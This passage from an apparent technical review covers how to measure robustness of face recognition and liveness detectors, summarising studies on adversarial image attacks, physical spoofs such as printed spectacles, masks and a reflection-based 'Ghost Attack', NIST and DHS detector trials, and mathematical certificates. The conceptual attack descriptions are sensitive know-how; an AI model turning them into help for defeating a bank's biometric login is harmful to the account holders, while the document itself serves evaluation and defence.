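A curve can also show that developers tuned a model to the test. Risse and colleagues found curves that bend at about the budget used in training. This could mean that training moved the decision boundary just past the images the benchmark checks and achieved little beyond that. A single test at the training budget would show the model at its best.

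### What the area under the curve hides

A buyer ranking several products will want one number for each, and the obvious candidate is the area under the curve. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends this area because a real attacker may change an image by any amount, and a person can often still recognise the image after a large, visible change. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) reviews a variant that counts only the area above the accuracy of random guessing.

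If the curve falls to zero, the area under it equals the average size of the smallest change that makes a pair fail. This average is 5.9 for A and 5.0 for B, so A scores higher even though half of its pairs fail at a budget of 3. A's five strong pairs raise its average, but each successful attack on one of its five weak pairs still gives the attacker access to someone's account.

Comparing areas also requires choosing a budget. If the tester stops the curve at 8, the areas are 4.9 for A and 5.0 for B, so B wins. If the tester stops at 9, A wins by 5.4 to 5.0. The result also depends on the scale of the axis. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10, the comparison depends on the geometric mean of the smallest changes, which is 4.0 for A and 4.9 for B, so B wins.

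*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* also describes a summary that fits authentication better, which is the share of the plausible range of changes that a model covers before its performance falls below a set level. If that level is 90% and the plausible range runs from 0 to 12, A covers one twelfth of the range and B covers a third. The tester still has to justify the level and the range, but strong pairs do less to hide weak ones.

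### Effort as the other axis

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, recommend two curves. One plots accuracy against the size of the change to the input. The other holds that size fixed and plots accuracy against the attack's effort, counted in iterations or queries to the model. If one defence falls to 0% accuracy after 10 iterations and another only after 100, the second resists the attack better, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

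The effort curve does not establish worst-case robustness, though it is easily misread that way. Dong and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. At a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, it kept 79.7% accuracy against an attack that estimates gradients from up to 20,000 queries, but only 23.5% against a white-box attack with the same perturbation budget. The noise probably spoils the gradient estimates, so more queries help the attacker little, but image changes that fool the network still exist.

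If a login locks after repeated failures and the attacker has to practise on the victim's account, only the first hundred or so queries of the effort curve matter. If he can practise on his own phone, the curve over size is more useful to the bank. Neither axis is the same as attack potential, which covers more than computation.

### The curve depends on the attack

A curve gives little sign of whether the attack behind it was weak. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, therefore compared the attacks rather than the defences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers, with at most 2,000 queries per image. For each image they kept the smallest successful change that any attack had found. The curve through these best results is the empirical attack frontier, and each attack gets a score for how closely its own curve approaches it:

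optimality = (box − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (box − area under the frontier)

The "box" is the model's clean accuracy times the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. For system B, the box is 1 × 6 = 6. If the ten distances above are the frontier, its area is 5.0. An attack that overestimates two of the distances by one grey level, without taking either above the limit of 6, has an area of 5.2 and an optimality of (6 − 5.2) ÷ (6 − 5.0), or 80%. For system A, the same error in area gives an optimality of 5.9 ÷ 6.1, or about 97%. Because the same error can give different scores on different models, testers should also look at the gap between the curves.

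No attack reached 100% on average across the models. The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 scored 97.6%, and the best ℓ2 attack scored 92.9%. The differences between versions of the same attack were much larger. An automatic version of PGD scored 90.9% for one norm in its original code but about 26% in a popular software library. The library version started the search from five random points instead of one and used up its queries too early. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A laboratory that reports only an attack's name therefore leaves out which implementation it used, which could change the curve considerably.

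### Thirty defences and four norms

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combined attacks into ensembles that approximate the frontier using a known amount of computation. The study used 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger collection of everyday photographs, with 1,000 images per model. None is a face recognition system. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the study tested ℓ0, which counts the changed values, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

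Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the average optimality most per added query. The resulting ensembles use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble extends the next smaller one. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13. The average optimality in the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles performed about equally well on models not used to choose them.

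Most robustness rankings use AutoAttack at one fixed budget, so it is the natural comparison. The next table gives results for the 13 held-out models at 12,000 queries. Lower accuracy means the attack found more failures.

| Norm | New ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at AutoAttack's usual budget | Average accuracy at that budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
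| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in ℓ2. One ImageNet model still classified 20.3% of the images correctly under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble. In ℓ∞, the norm that researchers have studied most, AutoAttack remained slightly better at its usual budget. Scionis and colleagues had to approximate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten budgets, so differences of a few tenths of a point in the results over the whole curve may not mean much.

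The defence frontier reverses the attack frontier so that defences can be ranked. For each image, it takes the smallest change that fools each model and keeps the largest of these, as if one could always switch to the model that resists best. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. If the lists for A and B give the pairs in the same order, their defence frontier is 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 12, with an area of 7.2. A then scores 82% and B 69%. The index has the same fault as any other area, and it also changes when someone adds a strong new model to the pool.

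The area under the curve hides where a model is strong, as the results of Scionis and colleagues show. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, model C19 has higher robust accuracy than C9 at the usual budget (70.3% against 58.9%), but C9 has the higher index (60.4% against 59.5%) because it holds up better against larger changes. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

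The ranking of defences often depended on the attack budget. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks across the tested budgets, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These counts include changes at budgets below the usual one. Crossings that happen only beyond the usual budget were rare in ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues observed only one, between two ImageNet models, among the 235 possible pairs of models for the same dataset. Some of the rank changes may also be unimportant. Four of the ImageNet models are within three percentage points of each other at the usual ℓ∞ budget, and with 1,000 images a difference that small could be partly chance.

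The evidence that curves cross is therefore strong at small budgets and in ℓ2, but weak for large ℓ∞ changes. Dong and colleagues found another ℓ∞ crossing well past the usual budget, between two adversarially trained models. These studies do not show whether the curves of face verifiers cross as often, but a tester could find out with the same method.

Larger differences appeared between norms. The best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. A face verifier with an excellent ℓ∞ curve might therefore do badly against changes confined to a few pixels. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so the curves can be far too high for defences that mask gradients.

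The ensembles are useful even to someone who distrusts the index. Suppose a developer has measured an existing model with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new one is better. If the new model's curve is already lower everywhere after 4,000 queries, the developer can reject it, because further attacks can only lower the curve and the new model would also lose at 12,000. This doesn't prove that the old model is more robust, since an attack outside the pool might break it too.

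### Attacks of different kinds

The curve's horizontal axis is attack strength, which is measured differently for each type of attack. Pixel changes are measured by a norm, warping by how far points in the image move, and artificial fog by its density. A tester therefore cannot conclude that a model resists fog better than warping just because it withstands fog at "strength 8" and warping at "strength 2".

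*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) calibrates attack strengths by how well a model can learn to resist them. It defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer did not know about and that leaves the correct answer unchanged. For each attack and strength, Kang, Sun and colleagues train models against that attack and record the best accuracy the models reach. They treat two attacks as comparably strong when these accuracies are similar.

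The range starts at the largest strength that such a model can withstand almost without loss. It ends where accuracy drops below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. Within it, Kang and colleagues pick six strengths whose reference accuracies best match those of the ℓ∞ attack. A model's score for one attack is then

score = 100 × (sum of its six accuracies) ÷ (sum of the six reference accuracies)

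For example, if the reference accuracies are 84, 82, 78, 70, 55 and 40, and a model reaches 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 5, its score is 100 × 245 ÷ 409, or about 60. The choice of strengths can change the conclusion. A model that Kang and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist slight warping well but failed under stronger warping.

They tested 48 models on 100 ImageNet categories. The last column of the next table averages the scores for six attacks that the table's models were not trained against: ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to the image's compressed form, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern.

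| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against ℓ2 changes of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against larger ℓ∞ changes raised the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average score for unforeseen attacks. A buyer who saw only the ℓ∞ results would pick a model that is worse on average against unforeseen attacks. But an average can hide poor performance against one kind of attack, just as an error rate pooled over attack species can. Separate curves for each kind of attack avoid this problem.

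If an attack is unusually hard to train against, its reference accuracies are low, so the calibration gives models a lenient score for it even if criminals find the attack easy to use. *Position* (2024), a paper on defences against unknown attacks, describes a later benchmark with 18 attacks outside the usual norms. It also observes that most of this research still concerns changes people cannot see, though attackers may well use visible ones.

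Human judgement is another way to calibrate attack strength for faces. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) changes facial attributes instead of adding pixel noise, and plots accuracy against a budget that limits the size of the edit. As the budget grew, the accuracy of the ArcFace model fell from 98.3% to 4.1%, and that of two versions of the FaceNet model fell to 12.6% and 7.3%. Beyond a budget of 1, however, the edit could turn the face into somebody else's, in which case a verifier is right to report a different person.

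*StyleAT* (2026), which proposes a defence against such edits, includes a study in which 181 participants verified identities with about 85% accuracy on unedited pairs. Their accuracy was 64.8% and 69.8% under mild settings of two editing attacks, and 33.2% and 47% under the strongest settings. The two attacks are roughly comparable at mild settings but not at the strongest. If the task was a plain choice between "same" and "different", 33.2% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the edit had largely removed the person's identity. A model's failures at the strongest settings are weak evidence about its security.

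### Confidence bands

The ten pairs for A and B are a sample, and another ten would give different curves. For a single budget, the tester can calculate an ordinary confidence interval. But someone who looks along the whole curve for the most striking gap needs a band that holds at all budgets at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, provides one. With n independent pairs and 95% confidence, the curve for all such pairs lies everywhere within

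h = √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

of the measured curve.

| Independent pairs | Width of the band on each side |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 percentage points |
| 100 | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 3,000 | 2.5 points |
| 18,445 | 1 point |

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a paper on single changes that fool a model on many images, uses this same formula, solved for n, to choose the sample size for one proportion. At that level of caution, covering the whole curve requires no extra pairs.

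With ten pairs, the bands of A and B overlap at every budget. Comparing the systems pair by pair is more sensitive because both were tested on the same pairs. At a budget of 3, their results differ on five pairs, and B does better on all five. If neither system were better, the same system would win all five one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, so even a lead of 100% to 50% just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The same calculation applies to A's lead at a budget of 8.

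When the distances come from an attack, the upper edge of the band is an upper limit on both the accuracy against that attack and the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could only lower the curve. The lower edge is a lower limit only on the accuracy against that attack.

Near the top of the curve, where a login has to operate, the band's margin of one percentage point is too wide for a system that should falsely match fewer than one stranger in 10,000. The exact bound for a budget fixed in advance works better there. If none of 3,000 impostors succeeds at that budget, the success rate of this attack is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Both calculations assume independent pairs, but face benchmarks often use the same person in several pairs, so the tester should resample people instead of pairs to see how much the curve changes.

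## Do measurements on digital images carry over to prints, screens and masks?

The robustness curves described so far measure changes to image files, so they apply fairly directly to injected files. An attacker who shows something to the camera cannot deliver exact pixels and also has to get past presentation attack detection (PAD), but has no reason to keep the changes small. A digital curve can therefore overstate or understate the danger from a printed attack.

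### From the file to the matcher

| Stage | What can happen to a computed pattern | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Printing or display | Colours shift and fine detail blurs | The attacker, before the attempt |
| Lighting and pose | Shadows, glare and a different viewing angle | Mostly the attacker, at an unattended login |
| Camera | Noise, automatic exposure, sharpening and compression | The device |
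| Face detection and cropping | The pattern moves or changes size | The system |
| PAD | The system rejects the attempt, whatever the matcher would have decided | The system |

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so designers of printed attacks use only colours that can be printed (*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, 2025). According to the same paper, attacks designed for visible light transfer poorly to systems that use near-infrared cameras, partly because these cameras filter the light. Such systems are not immune, though, since other researchers have designed printable glasses specifically to attack them.

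These losses explain why physical attacks rarely resemble the small perturbations in the robustness curves. If printing and photographing shift each colour by about 10 grey levels, they will probably obscure a perturbation of 4. An attacker can compensate by making much larger changes in a limited area, such as a pair of spectacle frames. We can infer little about resistance to such attacks from robust accuracy at ε = 4.

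### Averaging over what the attacker cannot control

Evaluators can simulate part of this journey. In a method called expectation over transformation, the attack program applies random changes of colour, angle, brightness and sharpness to the image and looks for a pattern that works well on average. In the notation used earlier, it minimises

average over random transformations t of D(t(x′), xʳ)

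where t(x′) is the attacker's image after one simulated capture and xʳ is the victim's photograph. The next table compares two invented patterns at a threshold of 1.432.

| Pattern | Distance for the unaltered file | Distances in four simulated captures | Average of the four | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.50, 1.80, 1.60, 1.30 | 1.55 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.35, 1.50, 1.40, 1.30 | 1.39 | 3 of 4 |

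B is the better choice for a print, although A would score better in a purely digital test. The evaluator should then score the pattern on fresh random draws, as with randomised defences.

A plain average over conditions still overstates robustness when the attacker can choose some of them. He can practise at home until he finds the lighting and head position that best suit his artefact, so a worst-case test should let him choose these and average only over factors he can't control, such as camera noise. The simulation may also differ from the real printer and camera, which an evaluator can only check by printing the pattern and photographing it.

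The success rate per login also depends on how the system combines video frames, so it can differ from the success rate per frame. Suppose a pattern has an independent 20% chance of matching in each frame. If one match in five frames is enough, the attacker gets in 67% of the time, but if all five must match, this falls to 0.03%. Consecutive frames are usually very similar, so the real figures would lie between these extremes.

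### Digital patches as a stand-in

Many tests of "physical" robustness involve no physical object. In *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) trained verifiers to resist patterns confined to part of the face, then tested them by replacing a patch of pixels in photographs. The attacker knew the model completely and could choose any pixel values within the patch. The results cover 27 people from a public collection of celebrity photographs.

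Each score in the next table is the probability that the model places a random pair of images of different people further apart than a random pair of images of the same person. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training | No attack | Spectacle frames, 2.6% of the image | Square patch, 2.5% | Eye patch, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple training with random patches | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| Earlier defence that searches for the worst patch position | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
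| New method, best version | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

The new method helps, but even a score of 0.868 is far too low for a login, and the score does not give the error rate at a strict threshold. Area is also an unreliable measure of a patch's strength. For the two better models, the eye patch did less damage than a square a quarter of its size. The attacker had fitted the small square to each image and searched for its best position, but had to use the same eye patch for several intruders.

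Arvinte and colleagues chose not to average over transformations, which makes their attacks stronger on average than printed ones of the same size. Their test is conservative in this respect, because if no pixel pattern in the frame area could turn a given photograph into a match, no printed pattern there could either. However, the search can miss such a pattern, and a real attacker can also turn his head, change the light or cover more of his face.

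### Spectacles, fabric masks and reflections

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide one's identity from face recognition, treats the 2016 spectacle frames of Sharif and colleagues as the foundation of research on wearable attacks. Later researchers put computed patterns on fabric masks, which became ordinary clothing during the COVID-19 pandemic. One method uses a single pattern for many wearers, and another searches for realistic-looking mask styles that let the wearer impersonate a chosen person.

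A spoof must get past PAD as well as the matcher. Suppose a matcher accepts 80% of presentations of some artefact, and PAD passes 5%. The full system then accepts at most 5%, and possibly none, if the presentations that pass PAD are all among the 20% that the matcher rejects. A study that omits PAD can therefore report a high success rate for an artefact that the full system would always reject.

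PAD should help more against adversarial fabric masks than against adversarial spectacles. In the US government's PAD test described below, the best algorithms for spotting evasion flagged all 1,209 images of people in ordinary protective masks while flagging 1% of genuine images. Such a detector would probably reject an adversarial fabric mask too, simply because it is a mask. But it could not reject all spectacles without locking out everyone who wears them.

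The meaning of a success rate also depends on the attack's goal. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a physical success rate of 57% for patterns that hide the wearer from YOLOv2, a program that finds people in images. This was an evasion attack on a program that does not compare faces, so the figure does not estimate how often impersonation would succeed at a login.

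Some recent physical attacks reportedly defeat PAD. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), 3D-printed face coverings from a project called AT3D can evade both recognition and anti-spoofing defences. Their designers adjusted the few numbers that describe a face's overall shape instead of each point on its surface, which made the attack transfer better to models they had no access to. But the paper also notes that recent physical attacks often require fabrication and equipment, or must be recomputed for each identity, which makes them harder to use at scale than an injected file.

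*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a newer attack that puts nothing on the attacker's face. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which a reflection appears to float in front of the real scene, so the camera records the attacker's face with features of the victim superimposed on it. Using consumer electronics, the attack had a high success rate against five open-source face recognition models. It also got past PAD algorithms and algorithms designed to detect blends of two faces. The researchers argue that it could defeat detectors that require the user to respond to a challenge, because the attacker can change the reflection in real time.

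*Ghost Attack* is strong evidence that one artefact can defeat a matcher and a detector together, since a repeatable success is enough to prove this is possible. It is weaker evidence of how often a bank's system would fail, because commercial products may use other detectors, several cameras or depth sensors. Independent tests of commercial PAD are a better guide to current performance, although they mostly use ordinary spoofs.

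### NIST's test of passive detectors

The largest of these tests, in early 2023, covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). All were passive, meaning they examined an existing image or video without asking the user to do anything. NIST ran them on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. It used only attacks already publicly documented, but did not tell developers in advance which ones.

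The table gives the best result for each impersonation attack, and these results often come from different algorithms. NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well.

| Attack type | Attack images | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
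| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, an operator would have to turn away a fifth of honest users, even with the best of 82 algorithms. This result is from 2023, and newer algorithms may do better, but a buyer who has seen only results for prints and silicone masks could be badly misled.

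The zoomed photographs are especially informative because only the zoom differs from the other attack. Error rates rose for all algorithms, in some cases considerably. Many detectors had probably relied on seeing the edge of the paper or the attacker's fingers, which an attacker can easily keep out of view.

The best algorithm missed none of the 207 images of silicone masks, which cost far more than photographs. This result doesn't support the idea that a more expensive artefact must be more dangerous, but it also doesn't prove that masks are easier to detect than zoomed photographs. Even if the images were independent, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of 1.4%, and they are not independent because they show the same few masks.

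Many algorithms made fewer detection errors on video than on a single still, although NIST had only 79 attack videos for impersonation. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms also beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack, but this gain might shrink if an attacker designed an artefact to fool all four.

### The Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests systems that validate identity remotely using a selfie and an identity document. Its trials also include active PAD, which requires the user to do something such as blink or turn their head.

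The first trial tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two systems of each type stopped every attack. On screen and print attacks, the median error rate was 2%, but one system missed 88%. The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, while the median active system accepted 85% of them. The active systems' error rate was 20% for people aged 46 or over and 9% for younger adults.

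In the next round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, three of the six active systems met DHS's minimum standard for missed attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. DHS anonymised the results, but some vendors then identified themselves.

| System | Type | Genuine users rejected | Attacks missed |
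|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Below 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Identy.io | Active | 6% | 0% |

Paravision (2026) says its system beat the best active one in both security and user experience. It did beat Idemia's, the only active system to meet every threshold. But Identy.io's system stopped every attack, and its only failure was rejecting more than 5% of users. A bank that cares more about fraud than about repeated selfies might well prefer it. Vendors with poor results had little reason to identify themselves, so the named systems are not a fair sample of the market.

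DHS sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C, with class C requiring the most specialised equipment. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked all class C attacks but missed too many attacks overall. Its failures must therefore have come from classes A and B, so a higher class did not mean a higher error rate. Aware's active system blocked everything in classes A and B.

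### When the room or the phone changes

Detectors can also fail when conditions differ from those their developers expected. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. Staff guided about half the volunteers through one session in office light and another in near darkness (0 to 20 lux). Every volunteer also used an app that took the picture automatically in good light.

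Before the test, the vendors configured their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues counted a system as satisfactory if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

| Capture | Satisfactory systems | Typical rejection rate in their statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good light, automatic | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Near darkness, with staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

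Some failure rates were much higher than the averages. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Pixel 7 and 4% on a Galaxy S22. Another rejected 25% to 44% in office light, depending on the phone, although its vendor's target was 1%. Buyers may therefore learn little from a result on one phone about how the same software performs on another.

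The study included no attacks, so it shows that darkness makes detectors reject more honest users, but not whether they also miss more spoofs. A detector that rejected every face in the dark, for example, would stop honest users and spoofs alike. Howard and colleagues warn that an operator who receives many complaints may relax the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks even in good light.

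The finding also suggests that operators may see a worse combination of errors than NIST reported. NIST adjusted each algorithm's threshold until the algorithm flagged 1% of the genuine images in the test, but an operator has to set the threshold beforehand, without knowing which rooms and phones people will use.

Evidence on unfamiliar artefacts is less direct. The developers in NIST's test did not know the attack types in advance, and error rates varied widely between types, which suggests that detecting one type does not ensure detecting another. But some types may be harder to detect, and developers may have trained on artefacts similar to some of those tested. To separate these effects, a tester would have to train the same detector with and without examples of a given artefact. Howard and colleagues warn that developers can also train on public datasets, so a good result on a public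 dataset may not carry over to new images.

### What should "strength" mean for a physical attack?

The norms that measure changes to pixels have no equivalent for prints and masks, so a robustness curve for these attacks needs a different horizontal axis. The quantity on that axis should put attacks in a clear order, be measurable again by a second laboratory, and relate to how often attacks succeed.

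| Candidate | Clear order? | Repeatable elsewhere? | Does error rise with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact quality | Within one species | Yes, with the same source images and equipment | Often within a species, but not reliably across species |
| Cost | Yes | Poorly, because prices vary | Not reliably |
| Preparation time | Yes | Poorly, because skill varies | Only if testers keep the best artefact so far |
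| Knowledge of the system | In broad steps | Yes, if the tester's access is defined | Usually, for a competent attacker |
| Number of attempts | Yes | Yes, with fixed rules | Cumulative success can never fall |

**Artefact quality** works best for comparing artefacts of a single species. A laboratory could print the same face at several resolutions, or show it with and without a visible edge, as NIST did. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* reports that high-quality make-up in particular can succeed at impersonation. Ranking a good print against a poor mask is much harder, because they give a detector different clues.

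Quality tests also need a repeatable set-up. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) tested interference with cameras by photographing stored face images on a laptop screen instead of recruiting volunteers. This kept the physical noise the same in every condition and made the test easier for other laboratories to repeat. The method is suitable for testing a matcher, but it cannot measure how often PAD rejects genuine users, because PAD should reject a face on a screen.

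The cost of a spoof is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. NIST's best algorithm detected every silicone mask, while hiding the edges of a photograph, which costs nothing, made detection harder. Prices also differ between countries and fall over time, so a mask that cost $300 in one test might cost $100 in the next.

**Preparation time** is easy to record but depends on who does the work. iBeta's time limits apply to testing, not preparation. The limit is eight hours in the *260501 CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) and 24 hours for each species and device in the *251021 ETC PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025). Both tests planned 150 attacks per species, and no attack succeeded in either. The letters cover different products and artefacts, so they cannot show whether the extra time made a difference. A curve over time would require repeated measurements as the same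 team improved its artefacts.

Knowing more about the recognition system should help an attacker, who can always ignore what he does not need. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* describes an experiment in which knowing the system made it possible, in some cases, to impersonate someone by adding marks to the face. But there are only a few natural levels of knowledge, such as no access, practice on a bought device and full access to the model, so the results would form a short series rather than a smooth curve.

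**The number of attempts** is the easiest axis to define. For each artefact, the tester records the first attempt that succeeds, much as a minimum-norm attack finds the smallest change that works. Suppose a laboratory makes ten masks and tries each ten times. Five masks first succeed on attempts 1, 2, 4, 4 and 9, and the other five fail all ten times.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
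| Masks that have succeeded | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, 65% of the masks would have succeeded within ten attempts, so the curve adds information to the first-attempt rate. A bank that locks accounts after five failures can read its risk from these masks off the curve at five attempts. For the result to be repeatable, the laboratory has to state whether the tester may change the lighting or adjust the mask between attempts. The curve shows only the effect of repeated attempts, not how well a better mask would do. The failure of five masks also does not protect against an attacker who can make more like the five that worked.

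## What can be proved mathematically about a face recognition system?

Attacks give only an upper bound on a face verifier's robust accuracy, while robustness certificates give a lower bound. The simplest certificate for face recognition uses trigonometry and a bound on how fast the features can change as the image changes.

### The cone around Anna's template

The network turns Ben's image x into a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow f(x) in a space with that many dimensions. The arrow's length, ‖f(x)‖, is called the *feature norm*. In an ordinary login, the network then scales the arrow to length one, so only its direction affects the decision. The verifier accepts Ben if the angle θ between his arrow and Anna's template is no larger than an acceptance angle τ.

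The squared distance between two arrows of length one is D = 2 − 2 cos θ, so this is the earlier rule in another form. The ArcFace threshold of D = 1.432 corresponds to an acceptance angle of about 73.5°.

All the arrows that the verifier accepts form a cone around Anna's template. Ben's arrow lies outside it, at an angle of θ − τ to the nearest part of its surface. The shortest way from the tip of his arrow to the cone meets the surface at a right angle, which gives a triangle with ‖f(x)‖ as its longest side. The distance to the cone is therefore ‖f(x)‖ · sin(θ − τ). (If θ − τ is more than 90°, the nearest point is the tip of the cone, and the distance is simply ‖f(x)‖.)

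The proof also has to link movements of the arrow to changes in the image. A network has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two images,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

An image change of ℓ2 size ε then moves the arrow by at most L · ε. If that is less than the distance to the cone, Ben stays rejected. His certified radius is

‖f(x)‖ · sin(θ − τ) ÷ L, for θ − τ up to 90°

The next table gives the results for a feature norm of 5, L = 1 and θ = 90°. The norm is only illustrative, but the angle is realistic, because unrelated arrows in so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The radii in this section use pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as research on certificates normally does. The last column shows the change in grey levels out of 255 when it is spread evenly over a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels.

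| Acceptance angle τ | The same threshold as D | Certified radius | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 1.65 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| 70° | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.2 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.3 |
| 50° | 0.71 | 3.21 | 4.2 |

A stricter threshold gives Ben a larger certified radius but Anna a smaller one. By the same geometry, an image of Anna at an angle θ below τ stays accepted within a radius of ‖f(x)‖ · sin(τ − θ) ÷ L. With a norm of 5, an angle of 40° and L = 1, that radius is 2.50 at τ = 70° but only 0.87 at τ = 50°.

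A radius of 2.2 grey levels per value would be respectable, since it is similar to the median change that attacks needed against the adversarially trained models in *RobFR*. A valid certified radius can't be larger than a change already known to fool the model, so the benchmark's results also mean that no proof method could give any of its undefended models a median radius above 0.71 grey levels per value.

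### The theorem for face recognition

For ordinary image classifiers, the equivalent result is well established. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by L√2. A face verifier has no class scores to compare, because the people who enrol are not the people in the training set.

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* with what they describe as the first certified robustness result for open-set face recognition, where the system must handle people who were not in its training data. Their main theorem is that a face recognition model with L = 1 in the ℓ2 norm is certifiably robust, the same condition as for classifiers. They also found that the certified radius is proportional to the feature norm and has an upper limit. Both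 findings are consistent with the cone formula, in which doubling ‖f(x)‖ doubles the radius, and the radius cannot exceed ‖f(x)‖ ÷ L because a sine is at most 1.

The feature norm, which is the length of the feature vector before scaling, matters because scaling keeps only the vector's direction. A tiny movement can reverse a very short vector but barely turns a long one. A bound on how far the unscaled vector moves therefore limits its change in direction only if its length is also known.

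### Making the constant small

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers, other than the attention layers discussed below, has a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an easily computed upper limit, but Brau and colleagues note that this limit is usually far too high. If each of 50 layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and the radius of 1.71 shrinks to 0.0002.

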